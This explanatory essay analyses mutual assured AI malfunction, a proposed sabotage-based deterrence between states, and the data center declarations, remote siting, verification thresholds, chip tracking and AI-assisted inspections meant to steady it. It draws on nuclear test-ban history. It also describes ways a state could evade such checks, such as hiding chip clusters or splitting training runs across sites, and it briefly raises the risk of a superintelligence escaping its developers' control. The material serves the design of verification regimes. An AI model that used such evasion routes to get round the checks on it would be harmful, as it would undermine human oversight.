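# Declared Data Centers, Remote Siting and AI-Assisted Inspection as Ways to Stabilize AI Deterrence

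## The standoff and the measures proposed to steady it

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between great powers, chiefly the United States and China. Each state refrains from trying to dominate its rivals through artificial intelligence because it expects them to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published that March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt formerly led Google, and Alexandr Wang led Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, at the time.

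A standoff based on threats of sabotage can break down, and its proposers and others have suggested ways to steady it. States would tell each other where their large data centers are, build them far from cities, and allow inspections that check what the computers are doing without exposing commercial or military secrets. AI systems might do some of the inspecting. These measures assume that a state's most advanced AI work happens at a few places that outsiders can find, which is roughly true today for engineering reasons.

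### Compute, training and inference

AI developers build and run their systems on specialised processors, usually called AI chips or GPUs. Compute is the capacity these chips supply, and researchers count it in chips or in operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Because chips differ in speed, researchers convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance.

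An AI model consists largely of its weights, a long list of numbers. In a training run, many thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to set these weights from data. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest run it knows of, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It finds that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

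A standard cabinet of 32 processors runs at about 128 petaFLOPS, or 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for each processor, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (June 2026). At that speed, one processor would need about 4,000 years to complete Grok 4's run. A hundred thousand would need about two weeks, and in practice a good deal longer, since no real run keeps its chips at peak speed.

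The chips in a training run also have to exchange partial results constantly, which is easier when they are close together, so developers concentrate them. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the site at New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses can already draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the whole city of San Diego averages about 800. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its power capacity has doubled more slowly, every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, presumably because newer chips do more work per watt. When Epoch AI launched its catalogue of these sites, it projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

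A data center that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide. Outsiders can find it and estimate its size, but their estimates vary a good deal. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory used a model to estimate that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts, according to Help Net Security, while Epoch AI's estimate is 824 megawatts. Construction between the two estimates may explain some of the difference.

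It is much harder to establish a data center's workload, meaning the computation it is performing at a given time, which a photograph of the roof does not show. Training a model uses the same kind of chip as inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests. Epoch AI's definition of an AI data center covers sites that experiment on, train and deploy models, often all three. Even within research, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that most of AI companies' compute goes to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models they never release.

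The concentration is also only partial. The 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI, frontier developers do not yet use most of the world's compute, so much of the compute that a foreign intelligence service can count serves cloud customers and ordinary products.

### Why rivals would sabotage a bid for monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state is about to become the only one to have it, its rivals have reason to act before the system exists, because their survival is threatened whether or not that state can control it. If the state keeps control, it could develop weapons that undo nuclear deterrence, leaving its rivals at its mercy. If it loses control, the system endangers everybody.

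Rival states would also have reason to act early. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) focus on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research entirely by themselves, each generation designing the next. A lead of a few months might then widen faster than anyone could close it. They argue that promises would not help, because Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises that a superintelligence would serve only peaceful ends. Rivals would also have ways to interfere, since frontier work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to move underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

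The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Nuclear deterrence works through retaliation, whereas sabotage under MAIM happens while the rival is still building. Hendrycks and Khoja infer that the threat of sabotage does not depend on an ability to hit back after an attack, and that it can deter even if nobody could prove who was responsible.

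Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the threat as an escalation ladder that rises from espionage to covert sabotage, overt cyberattack, kinetic attack (physical force) and finally broader hostilities between the states. A state that starts on a low rung can signal that a project alarms it and give the other side time to stop.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined rival. They argue that a state that halts its program loses it, and would lose about as much if the program were sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and answer that the threat can be useful without stopping the project. A state that races anyway has to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research. It would also have a reason to avoid the methods that most alarm its rivals, such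 as an intelligence recursion. If it refuses talks and inspections as well, its rivals learn what it intends. They add that, in practice, a state that foresaw all this would not race. Their answer is a decent argument that the threat would cause delay, but the argument that it would prevent a race depends on that last prediction, for which there is no precedent.

The standoff's proposers do not expect it to last forever. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to hold for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify better. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper critical of the race, also judges the standoff temporary, because chips and algorithms will keep improving. Barnett and Scher (2025) show the resulting difficulty most clearly in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international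 halt to frontier AI. They write that each side must be able to detect and stop dangerous work within the time the other would need to complete it in secret, which they call breakout time. Huge training runs give plenty of warning, but there might be almost none if a modest amount of extra training on an existing model were enough.

### How it could go wrong

A state might mistake a harmless facility for a threat, or miss a real advance. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits, gives an example of each error. In the first, a hypothetical, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud service. Washington sabotages the project and China retaliates. The second is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese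 model released in January 2025 that took senior officials in Washington by surprise. Counting chips would not have predicted it, because its developers needed far less infrastructure than American companies did for comparable systems.

A strike might also land near a city, where the number of dead could decide how the attacked state responds. Physical attacks on data centers have already happened. Help Net Security reports that on March 1, 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Services failed across the region. Iran later threatened a $30 billion data center in the Emirates, but no strike followed. The episode shows that a state will attack data centers in a conflict, but these were commercial cloud sites, so it is weak evidence that a state would attack one to prevent superintelligence.

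The standoff could also escalate without either side wanting it to. Arnold describes a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack if it suspects a breakthrough, and so decides to attack first. Uncertainty alone can drive this, even when superintelligence is not near. Barnett and Scher worry about the escalation ladder, which would need small steps between responses and a recognised way to de-escalate.

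Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That seems right, so the main question becomes whether the proposed remedies would work. If states cannot see each other's projects well enough, the standoff keeps the dangers of the race and adds a constant expectation of sabotage.

### Which proposal comes from where

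In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose to keep the standoff from escalating mostly through communication. They argue that states should explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. States should also have ways to stop a project without physical force, and should keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue regimes, whom threats against their AI projects would not restrain.

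Remote siting is meant to protect cities by placing data centers away from large populations, as missile silos were during the Cold War.

To keep a facility from being misread, the proposal calls for transparency, including inspections. Spying alone would leave a government guessing whether a site is building a destabilizing system or running a consumer chatbot. The threat of sabotage gives each state leverage to demand a closer look, and gives the owner of a harmless site a reason to allow one. Since neither side would want foreign engineers reading its code, the proposal suggests using AI systems, called AI verifiers, to examine code and commands on site and report only a limited verdict, perhaps a single yes or no. Arnold objected in 2025 that no such tools existed, and that they might arrive only after AI had passed the thresholds that mattered.

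The MAIM proposal also includes an understanding that states will not fortify their data centers against attack, although such protection would normally be prudent. Under MAIM, a state that puts its computers beyond reach has escaped the threat that restrains it, and its rivals may feel they must act before the fortifications are finished. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 similarly limited missile defenses because they could undermine nuclear deterrence. The risk of theft makes this restraint difficult. As Barnett and Scher observe, security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for a rival state to look in and, if necessary, interfere. Nobody has shown how to maintain security at that level.

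Barnett and Scher take the idea further toward formal agreement, though more as research questions than recommendations. They ask whether states could ban data centers in bunkers or on submarines, and whether tracking the location of every AI chip, starting early, would make a secret site much less likely. They think agreements against secrecy may have to come first, since without them no country could trust another not to have a hidden project.

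*Superintelligence Strategy* does not build its scheme on formal declarations, which come from reports on verifying AI agreements published between 2024 and 2026. A declaration is a formal statement to another state of where a data center is, what it contains and what its owner uses it for. In one such article, *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) sets out a model agreement between the United States and China. Each country would announce in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and would promise not to conduct any such run undeclared or unmonitored. Development could continue, but each side would have warning of the other's large training runs. Daley argues that this agreement, though weaker than a ceiling on capability, would be useful as long as neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a lead could become permanent, the leading country would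 have little reason to sign.

These proposals require different amounts of cooperation. On its own, a government can build data centers in remote places, leave them unfortified and spell out its escalation ladder, but inspections and declarations need the other side's consent. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, and they count verification among the features of the more stable forms.

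Some RAND analysts would steady the competition in nearly the opposite way. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* pairs resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience conflicts with deliberate exposure because every step that helps a data center survive an attack also weakens the threat on which MAIM relies.

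The premise is disputed. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, conclude in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that even human-level AI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that governments are sure enough of each other's resolve for the standoff to arise by default. Without settling that dispute, one can still ask what each measure would do if such a standoff did exist.

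## Deciding what the checks must prove

Before two governments can bargain over declarations or inspections, they have to decide what the checks should establish. A government that wants to keep the standoff stable needs evidence that each side can still stop the other, while one that wants to cap AI development needs evidence that nobody has gone over the cap. Inspectors could use much of the same equipment for both, but would need different results from it.

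Verification for stability is meant to show that neither side is escaping the other's power to stop its AI development. Both may continue that development, but each wants to know where the other's large sites are, roughly what they are used for, and whether sabotage would still work on them.

Verification for limits is meant to show that neither side exceeds an agreed ceiling on AI development. The ceiling could apply to the number of operations in one training run, the speed of a group of linked chips, or something else that inspectors can measure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under supervision. Inspectors then have to make sure that supervised sites follow the rules, that new chips go only to those sites, and that no large stock of existing chips stays hidden.

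| | Verification for stability | Verification for limits |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Could each side still find and stop the other's dangerous projects? | Has either side gone over the ceiling? |
| Quantity measured | Location, rough size, broad type of work, exposure to attack | Chips, operations per run or operations a second, at every site the ceiling covers |
| Precision needed | Coarse for a known site, but large hidden sites matter a great deal | Fine enough that errors, added up over all sites, stay small beside the ceiling |
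| Speed needed | Faster than the rival can finish, with time left for sabotage | Before a forbidden run ends, if the aim is to prevent it; later if penalties are enough |
| Cost of a false alarm | Sabotage of a harmless site, and perhaps retaliation | A diplomatic dispute, more intrusive inspections, perhaps the end of the treaty |
| Cost of a miss | A lead that the other side cannot undo | An advantage for the cheater, and a ceiling that nobody trusts |

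Two outside estimates for OpenAI's site in Abilene differ by a factor of nearly three. A rival could conclude from either that the site is large and worth watching, but an inspector enforcing a ceiling could do very little with a range that wide.

Daley's proposed agreement, under which states would announce large training runs in advance, falls somewhere between the two. Inspectors would have to measure runs against a threshold, but a state could lawfully cross it by giving notice. Timing matters as much under his scheme as under MAIM. He points out that if inspectors detect an undeclared run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the other side learns about the run but gets no warning.

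### One site under both standards

Suppose that a state declares a site with 100,000 chips, each equal to an Nvidia H100, and that inspectors could miss another 10,000.

If the extra chips are in the same building, a rival concerned with stability has lost little. The site draws about 110 megawatts instead of 100, and a training run that would have taken thirty days finishes about three days sooner, but cutting the power still stops all the computing there.

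If the extra chips are somewhere else, they keep working after the rival has sabotaged the declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites would usually find a separate site of 10,000 chips, though not necessarily one that its owner was trying to hide. Missing such a site would be dangerous under either standard if 10,000 chips could run an intelligence recursion on their own. To rule out extra chips at the declared site, inspectors could check for hidden rooms that could hold an undeclared cluster, as Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

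Under a ceiling, the same error can be serious wherever the chips are. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision common in training, so 10,000 of them reach about 10¹⁹ at peak speed and perhaps a third of that in a real run. The ceilings Koopmanschap and Barten collected from earlier proposals range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations per training run. The lowest comes from a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would also forbid more than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model.

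At a third of peak speed, the missed chips would reach 10²³ operations in about eight hours, 10²⁴ in three and a half days, 10²⁵ in about five weeks, and 10²⁷ in more than nine years. The declared chips could do the same work ten times faster, but inspectors are watching what those chips run. So missing 10,000 chips would defeat a strict ceiling within days but hardly matter under a loose one.

Some proposals also cap a cluster's speed. One sets the limit at 10²⁰ operations a second, almost exactly the declared site's peak speed, so the extra chips would put the site 10 percent over. Negotiators could allow for a known error by setting the ceiling somewhat below the level that worries them. This gets harder when the error is repeated across sites. If inspectors missed 10,000 chips at each of twenty sites, they would miss 200,000 in total, twice the size of the original site. Even then, a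 rival concerned only with stability could stop all twenty sites.

Checking a ceiling also takes more equipment. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think states could verify rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme they describe would require special verification hardware inside the data centers, plus a separate data center that both sides had checked and trusted to run private computations. By contrast, a state can start verification for stability with its own satellites.

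### Exposed sites and protected sites

The two standards also conflict on how well a state may defend its data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable" to each other.

A state that has accepted a ceiling on compute has given up the option of building more in a crisis, so the compute it may legally keep is worth more to it. It has also told its rivals where its data centers are. It will want guards, backup power and perhaps air defenses, and it can fairly say that these protect lawful work. A rival that still relies on sabotage may see the same defenses as preparation for a breakout.

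Scher and colleagues would gather nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities, but they choose not to recommend building those facilities away from population centers. They reason that other states could probably shut down the data centers of a state that broke the agreement without much collateral damage, and that data centers already stand near cities. They accept that a different agreement might treat AI data centers as military facilities.

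Gathering the chips together would also make it possible to shut them down without force. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator could cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point, and they treat complete shutdown as the last resort. But the host state controls the building. If it expelled the inspectors and turned the power back on, sabotage would again be the other side's only option, now against a protected site.

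So a treaty can safely allow protected sites only if the parties trust some means of enforcement other than sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that they would, expecting wary rivals to reject voluntary halts unless there is a robust way to detect violations and prevent them from succeeding. A compromise might permit defenses against thieves and terrorists but not against a great power, much as the ABM Treaty allowed each superpower limited missile defense. But this would face the problem Barnett and Scher raised about holding security between those two levels.

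### Can rivals see enough?

Both standards depend on what one state can observe about another. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers, argues that the United States and China cannot observe each other well enough for MAIM to work. He starts from a premise its proposers accept, that a state can sabotage a dangerous project in time only if it knows about the project, and then gives reasons it might not know.

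One reason is that the things a rival can count may not track progress. MAIM relies on compute, chips and data centers, but advances in algorithms, model architecture and efficient learning from data may matter just as much. Daley partly answers this by arguing that large training runs are worth monitoring for now, because they take chips, power and coordination and leave evidence before the model is finished. He accepts that this will not last. Better algorithms could let a run below the threshold produce the capability the threshold was meant to prevent, and reasoning models can gain new abilities from more computation at inference, without another training run. Arnold's point therefore seems stronger for the long term than for the next few years, at least while the most capable models come from the largest clusters.

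Another reason is speed. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a fast takeoff, in which superintelligence arrives within minutes, hours or days, too quickly for spies or inspectors to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. If those projections prove too optimistic, they say, states could use the same transparency measures to enforce earlier red lines with wider margins.

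Arnold also worries that frontier AI development is spread too widely. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories doing it and several more in allied European countries, many with more than one site. He thinks spying is easier for China, because security at Western laboratories is lax and Chinese firms are closer to their government, although American analysts can study the models that Chinese companies release openly. The spread is less of a problem for verification than for espionage, because an inspector does not have to follow every laboratory if only a few places can host a frontier training run.

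His last reason is that watching a rival can itself raise tensions. Spying to follow a rival's progress looks much like spying to copy it, and a state that fears sabotage has a motive to spread false information that understates its progress. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence services already routinely spy on rival technology, even when the stakes are low. This answers the charge that MAIM would cause the spying, but not the concern that it gives states a new reason to spread false information.

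Even if each side could see everything the other was doing, they might disagree about which projects are dangerous enough to attack. In nuclear deterrence, the line is a nuclear attack, as Wildeford observes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the line for AI. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that a developer could approach that line in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. A model built to write software may also be good at AI research, and developers can add to its abilities after training in ways they did not foresee. If the developers cannot predict what a model will be able to do, a foreign government is unlikely to.

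He also argues that it is circular to expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. If the threat applies only when a rival crosses a red line, and nobody can tell whether it has without transparency, the threat cannot produce that transparency. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something broader, such as AI projects that are not clearly dangerous or assets unrelated to AI, but Abecassis regards that as unprecedented and close to blackmail. Threatening sabotage if a rival refuses an inspection would be somewhat narrower, since other states can see a large site without knowing its workload, but it would still mean threatening sites that might be harmless.

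In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be useless, and expect continuing talks between states to make the line clearer. The comparison holds only partly, because everybody would notice if the grid failed and only the response would be uncertain, while a rival may not know that a state has automated its AI research.

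Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to things that outsiders can monitor, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. He accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. It would also turn a deterrence scheme into something close to a ceiling, which requires greater precision.

### How many inspections are enough?

No check catches everything, so under either standard somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain faced this problem between 1958 and 1963, when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Experts thought they could detect most explosions in the air or under water, but they could not always tell the seismic waves of an underground explosion from those of an earthquake. Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government expected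 the inspectors to spy.

The number of visits began as a technical estimate. According to Richards and Zavales's history of the talks, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), the United States proposed in February 1960 to inspect about 30 percent of unidentified tremors. It expected this to mean around twenty visits a year in the Soviet Union, which it thought would be enough to deter cheating. The Soviet Union held that the number was a political matter. It offered three visits in August 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

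The science behind the estimates was also poor. In 1959 Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that each year the Soviet Union and China would have between 100 and 500 earthquakes indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s it was clear the true number was about zero.

After the Cuban missile crisis the two sides came closer. According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on December 19, 1962, that he would accept at most two or three inspections a year. Kennedy wanted eight to ten, but by February 1963 the American figure had dropped to seven.

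*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* (1963) outlined a compromise on the number of inspections. Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, noted that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, two remote areas with few military secrets. The Soviet Union could keep its limit of three inspections for the whole country and allow two more in the Kuriles alone. Wiesner judged that this would deter secret tests about as well as five inspections anywhere. If the parties counted inspections over five years instead of annually, Washington could conduct as many as seven in a single year.

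His proposal shows that the disputed number meant little by itself, because it also mattered where the inspectors could go and how they worked. According to a United Nations record of the talks, the American delegate explained that his government had offered seven inspections on the basis of particular inspection arrangements. In March 1963 The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that by asking for only seven, Washington had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few inspections.

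Domestic politics made agreement harder. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a complete ban even if the two governments had agreed on a number. Opponents pointed to a way of cheating called cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground hole. One physicist calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, while a government panel estimated a factor of about ten. By 1965, the United States had spent more than the planned $3.2 million on a project to build a cavity for a test equal to 100 tons of explosive, and had not begun construction. Decoupling was a real method, but this attempt suggests that it would have been slow and expensive, and the work would have been hard to hide.

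The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty because they could not agree on how to inspect them. The treaty took ten days to negotiate in July 1963, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but had no provision for inspections. Each side relied on national technical means, meaning its own sensors and intelligence. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground testing as well as Washington had wanted in 1963.

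An AI treaty that covered only what is easy to watch could have a similar result. If it limited training runs at large data centers, developers would have a reason to move work to small hidden clusters or spend more on further training existing models.

Daley uses the test-ban dispute to argue that "adequate" verification is a political settlement. Detection limits and false-alarm rates can be measured, but governments decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. For AI, governments would have to agree on how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably, and how soon. Otherwise, opponents could present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement was unverifiable.

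He expects the problem to reinforce itself. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better AI analysis can make this worse, because the tools that find a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless data.

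To slow this down, he proposes that experts from both countries test what each method can detect and what it reveals before their governments take fixed positions. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI is changing too fast for a process that long, so he suggests short cycles of testing, which could start as separate national or unofficial exercises.

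## Writing the declaration

Once two governments agree on what their checks must prove, each has to write down what it will tell the other. They first have to decide how large a data center must be to go on the list. If they list only the largest sites, they leave out computing that a rival has reason to fear, but if they set the minimum too low, the list fills with university server rooms.

### Which sites to list

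MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets a very low threshold, requiring governments to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. One rack of 72 current Nvidia chips exceeds it, and so do three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building. The treaty treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on one task.

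Governments have used much higher thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a 2023 American executive order that required cloud companies to report clusters exceeding both 10²⁰ operations a second and 100 gigabits a second of networking. That is roughly 100,000 H100s, about 6,000 times MIRI's figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act applies its threshold of 10²⁵ operations to the training of a model, wherever that happens. All these rules depend on figures that companies report themselves, and Ansari finds that no government has an independent technical way to check them.

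A threshold on training runs suits a ceiling better than a standoff, because a rival can learn from a list of runs what a developer is doing but not where to go to stop it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a related scheme in which whoever holds the chips reports totals of AI computation to a national agency and an international one. Later the hardware would report directly. This would suit a ceiling very well, but only if the reported totals are accurate. Ansari lists tamper-resistant meters on chips among the ideas that still need research. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but the counters were built for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can get at them.

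Negotiators could also set the threshold in megawatts, which outsiders can estimate without entering the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, another MIRI report, give two reasons to be careful. Ordinary computing used more than 80 percent of data center power at the time, so a power threshold would also cover banks, web hosts and classified government networks. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so a threshold of 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 8,000 H100s, would allow the equivalent of about 34,000 after three years.

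A threshold in H100-equivalents avoids that second problem but does not account for progress in algorithms. Scher and Thiergart estimate that training that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed about 1,000 two years later, so any fixed threshold will loosen with time. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the cluster-size threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

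The two measures work best together. Chip count could determine which sites need a full entry, and power could determine which other buildings a government should expect questions about.

### Sixteen chips or ten thousand

The table compares MIRI's threshold with a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest site that MIRI's researchers think intelligence services could probably find. The shorter times assume low-precision arithmetic at half of peak speed, as MIRI does, and the longer ones assume ordinary precision at a third of peak speed.

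| | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the chips at 2025 prices | About $500,000 | About $300 million |
| Power | About 20 kilowatts | About 12 megawatts |
| Who must report | AI companies and cloud providers, but also universities and start-ups | Mostly large cloud companies, AI developers and governments |
| Finding a site that its owner left out | Quite difficult | Probably easy |
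| Time for a site at the threshold to reach 10²⁴ operations | 2 to 6 years | 1 to 4 days |
| Time for it to match Grok 4's training run | 1,000 to 3,000 years | 1.6 to 5 years |

The higher threshold looks adequate for a standoff as long as each unlisted site works alone, because a rival has plenty of time to notice a frontier run that lasts two years or more. But developers can split a training run between sites, and Google had already trained its Gemini models across several data centers when Scher and Thiergart wrote. Newer methods can work over slower links because the sites exchange results less often.

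With a threshold of 10,000 chips, a state could lawfully leave twenty sites of 9,000 chips each undeclared. If it pooled them perfectly, those 180,000 chips would match the compute of Grok 4's training run in about one to three months. Real pooling would be less efficient. Scher and Thiergart use an extra cost of 30 percent as an illustration, and judge that a government determined to cheat would easily afford it.

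Sixteen chips are far too few for a frontier run, but an owner could still use them to break MIRI's rules. At MIRI's assumed speed, they would reach the draft's limit on further training of an existing model in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues defend the sixteen-chip figure mainly by pointing to the ceiling of 10²⁴ for new models, and concede that the figure may have to fall to eight. Two such clusters together could reach 10²⁴ in a year. The draft forbids owners to link them, but inspectors would have no way to notice if the register left both clusters out.

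The right threshold therefore depends on the standard. A rival that only wants to be able to stop a frontier project doesn't much need a list of small clusters. It could probably accept a threshold of a few thousand chips per site if each state also declared its national total, which would show how many chips sit in sites too small to list. Under a strict ceiling on training, a threshold close to MIRI's seems hard to avoid.

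### What each entry contains

MIRI's register would list the location of each cluster, the type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and the connections between them. The kind of register Scher and Thiergart describe also names the owner and is updated when the chips are resold.

Declared chip types and quantities let the other side calculate a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, and serial numbers let it check that figure. Inspectors can pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 5 percent of the listed chips had gone elsewhere, a random check of about 60 would find at least one missing 95 percent of the time. Serial numbers also stop a state from showing the same chips at two sites, and inspectors can compare them with the manufacturers' sales records. These checks would not reveal chips that the owner never listed.

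Network links matter because they determine whether chips in different places can be pooled to train a model. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The group could answer users' questions, which takes little data, but could not exchange the large updates that joint training needs. Two sites with the same number of chips could therefore pose very different risks, depending on their outside connections.

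MIRI's register has no entry for power supply, which would be a useful cross-check. Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that inspectors could estimate a site's number of operations from its energy use, though perhaps only well enough to expose large violations. A claim of 5,000 H100s at a site drawing 60 megawatts would need explaining, since that many should draw about six megawatts.

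A site's declared use is the hardest entry to test. In an early stage of MIRI's proposed path to its treaty, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware that runs it, and the locations and capacities of the data centers, but not the model's weights or algorithms. Such reports are useful even before anyone can verify them, because lying in writing carries a risk that staying silent does not.

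### The first exchange and later changes

The first exchange would probably be the hardest. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that millions of AI chips already existed and that, as far as they knew, nobody had kept a central record of them. MIRI's draft gives governments 120 days to find their clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit the register. Governments could start from the sales records of chip makers and server companies, and require owners by law to report. There is a precedent in the START I treaty of 1991, which included a confidential exchange of coordinates and site diagrams for strategic arms.

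Scher and colleagues also consider a staged version. Governments would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, sites above 10,000 in the next thirty, and progressively smaller sites after that. This would match the order in which foreign intelligence can check the list, but it would also give a cheater more time to hide smaller stocks, which others cannot easily find. Each side would do well to estimate the other's sites before the exchange, since a later estimate would be partly based on the list it is meant to check.

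The draft then requires an updated copy of the register at least every 90 days, and 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, at home or abroad. The technical body must approve each move, and inspectors may watch it. Broken chips stay on the register until someone certifies their destruction, so working chips can't be removed from it just by reporting them broken.

In the 90 days between updates, 10,000 H100s running at a third of peak speed could do about 26 times the computing that the draft allows for a new model. The quarterly update can therefore serve only as an inventory, and the advance notice matters far more. A standoff would also call for notice of changes that don't involve moving chips, such as a new connection between two sites.

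### Following the chips instead of the buildings

Scher and Thiergart would build verification mainly around chips and treat the search for secret data centers as a supplement. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state that had the chips could hide such a site. About 500 data centers worldwide already drew more than 10 megawatts, so a small AI cluster could be hidden among many larger ones. Inspecting buildings would also bring foreign inspectors into sites that have nothing to do with AI, some of them secret.

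Advanced chips, on the other hand, come from fewer than 20 factories, by Scher and Thiergart's count. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and follow it to a declared site, where cameras and guards at the perimeter would show whether it stayed. This needs no new technology, but inspectors would need a good deal of access.

The other method, which researchers call location attestation, is to check where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. A trusted server sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from within about 150 kilometers of the server. A chip can delay its reply to seem farther away, but it cannot seem closer. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

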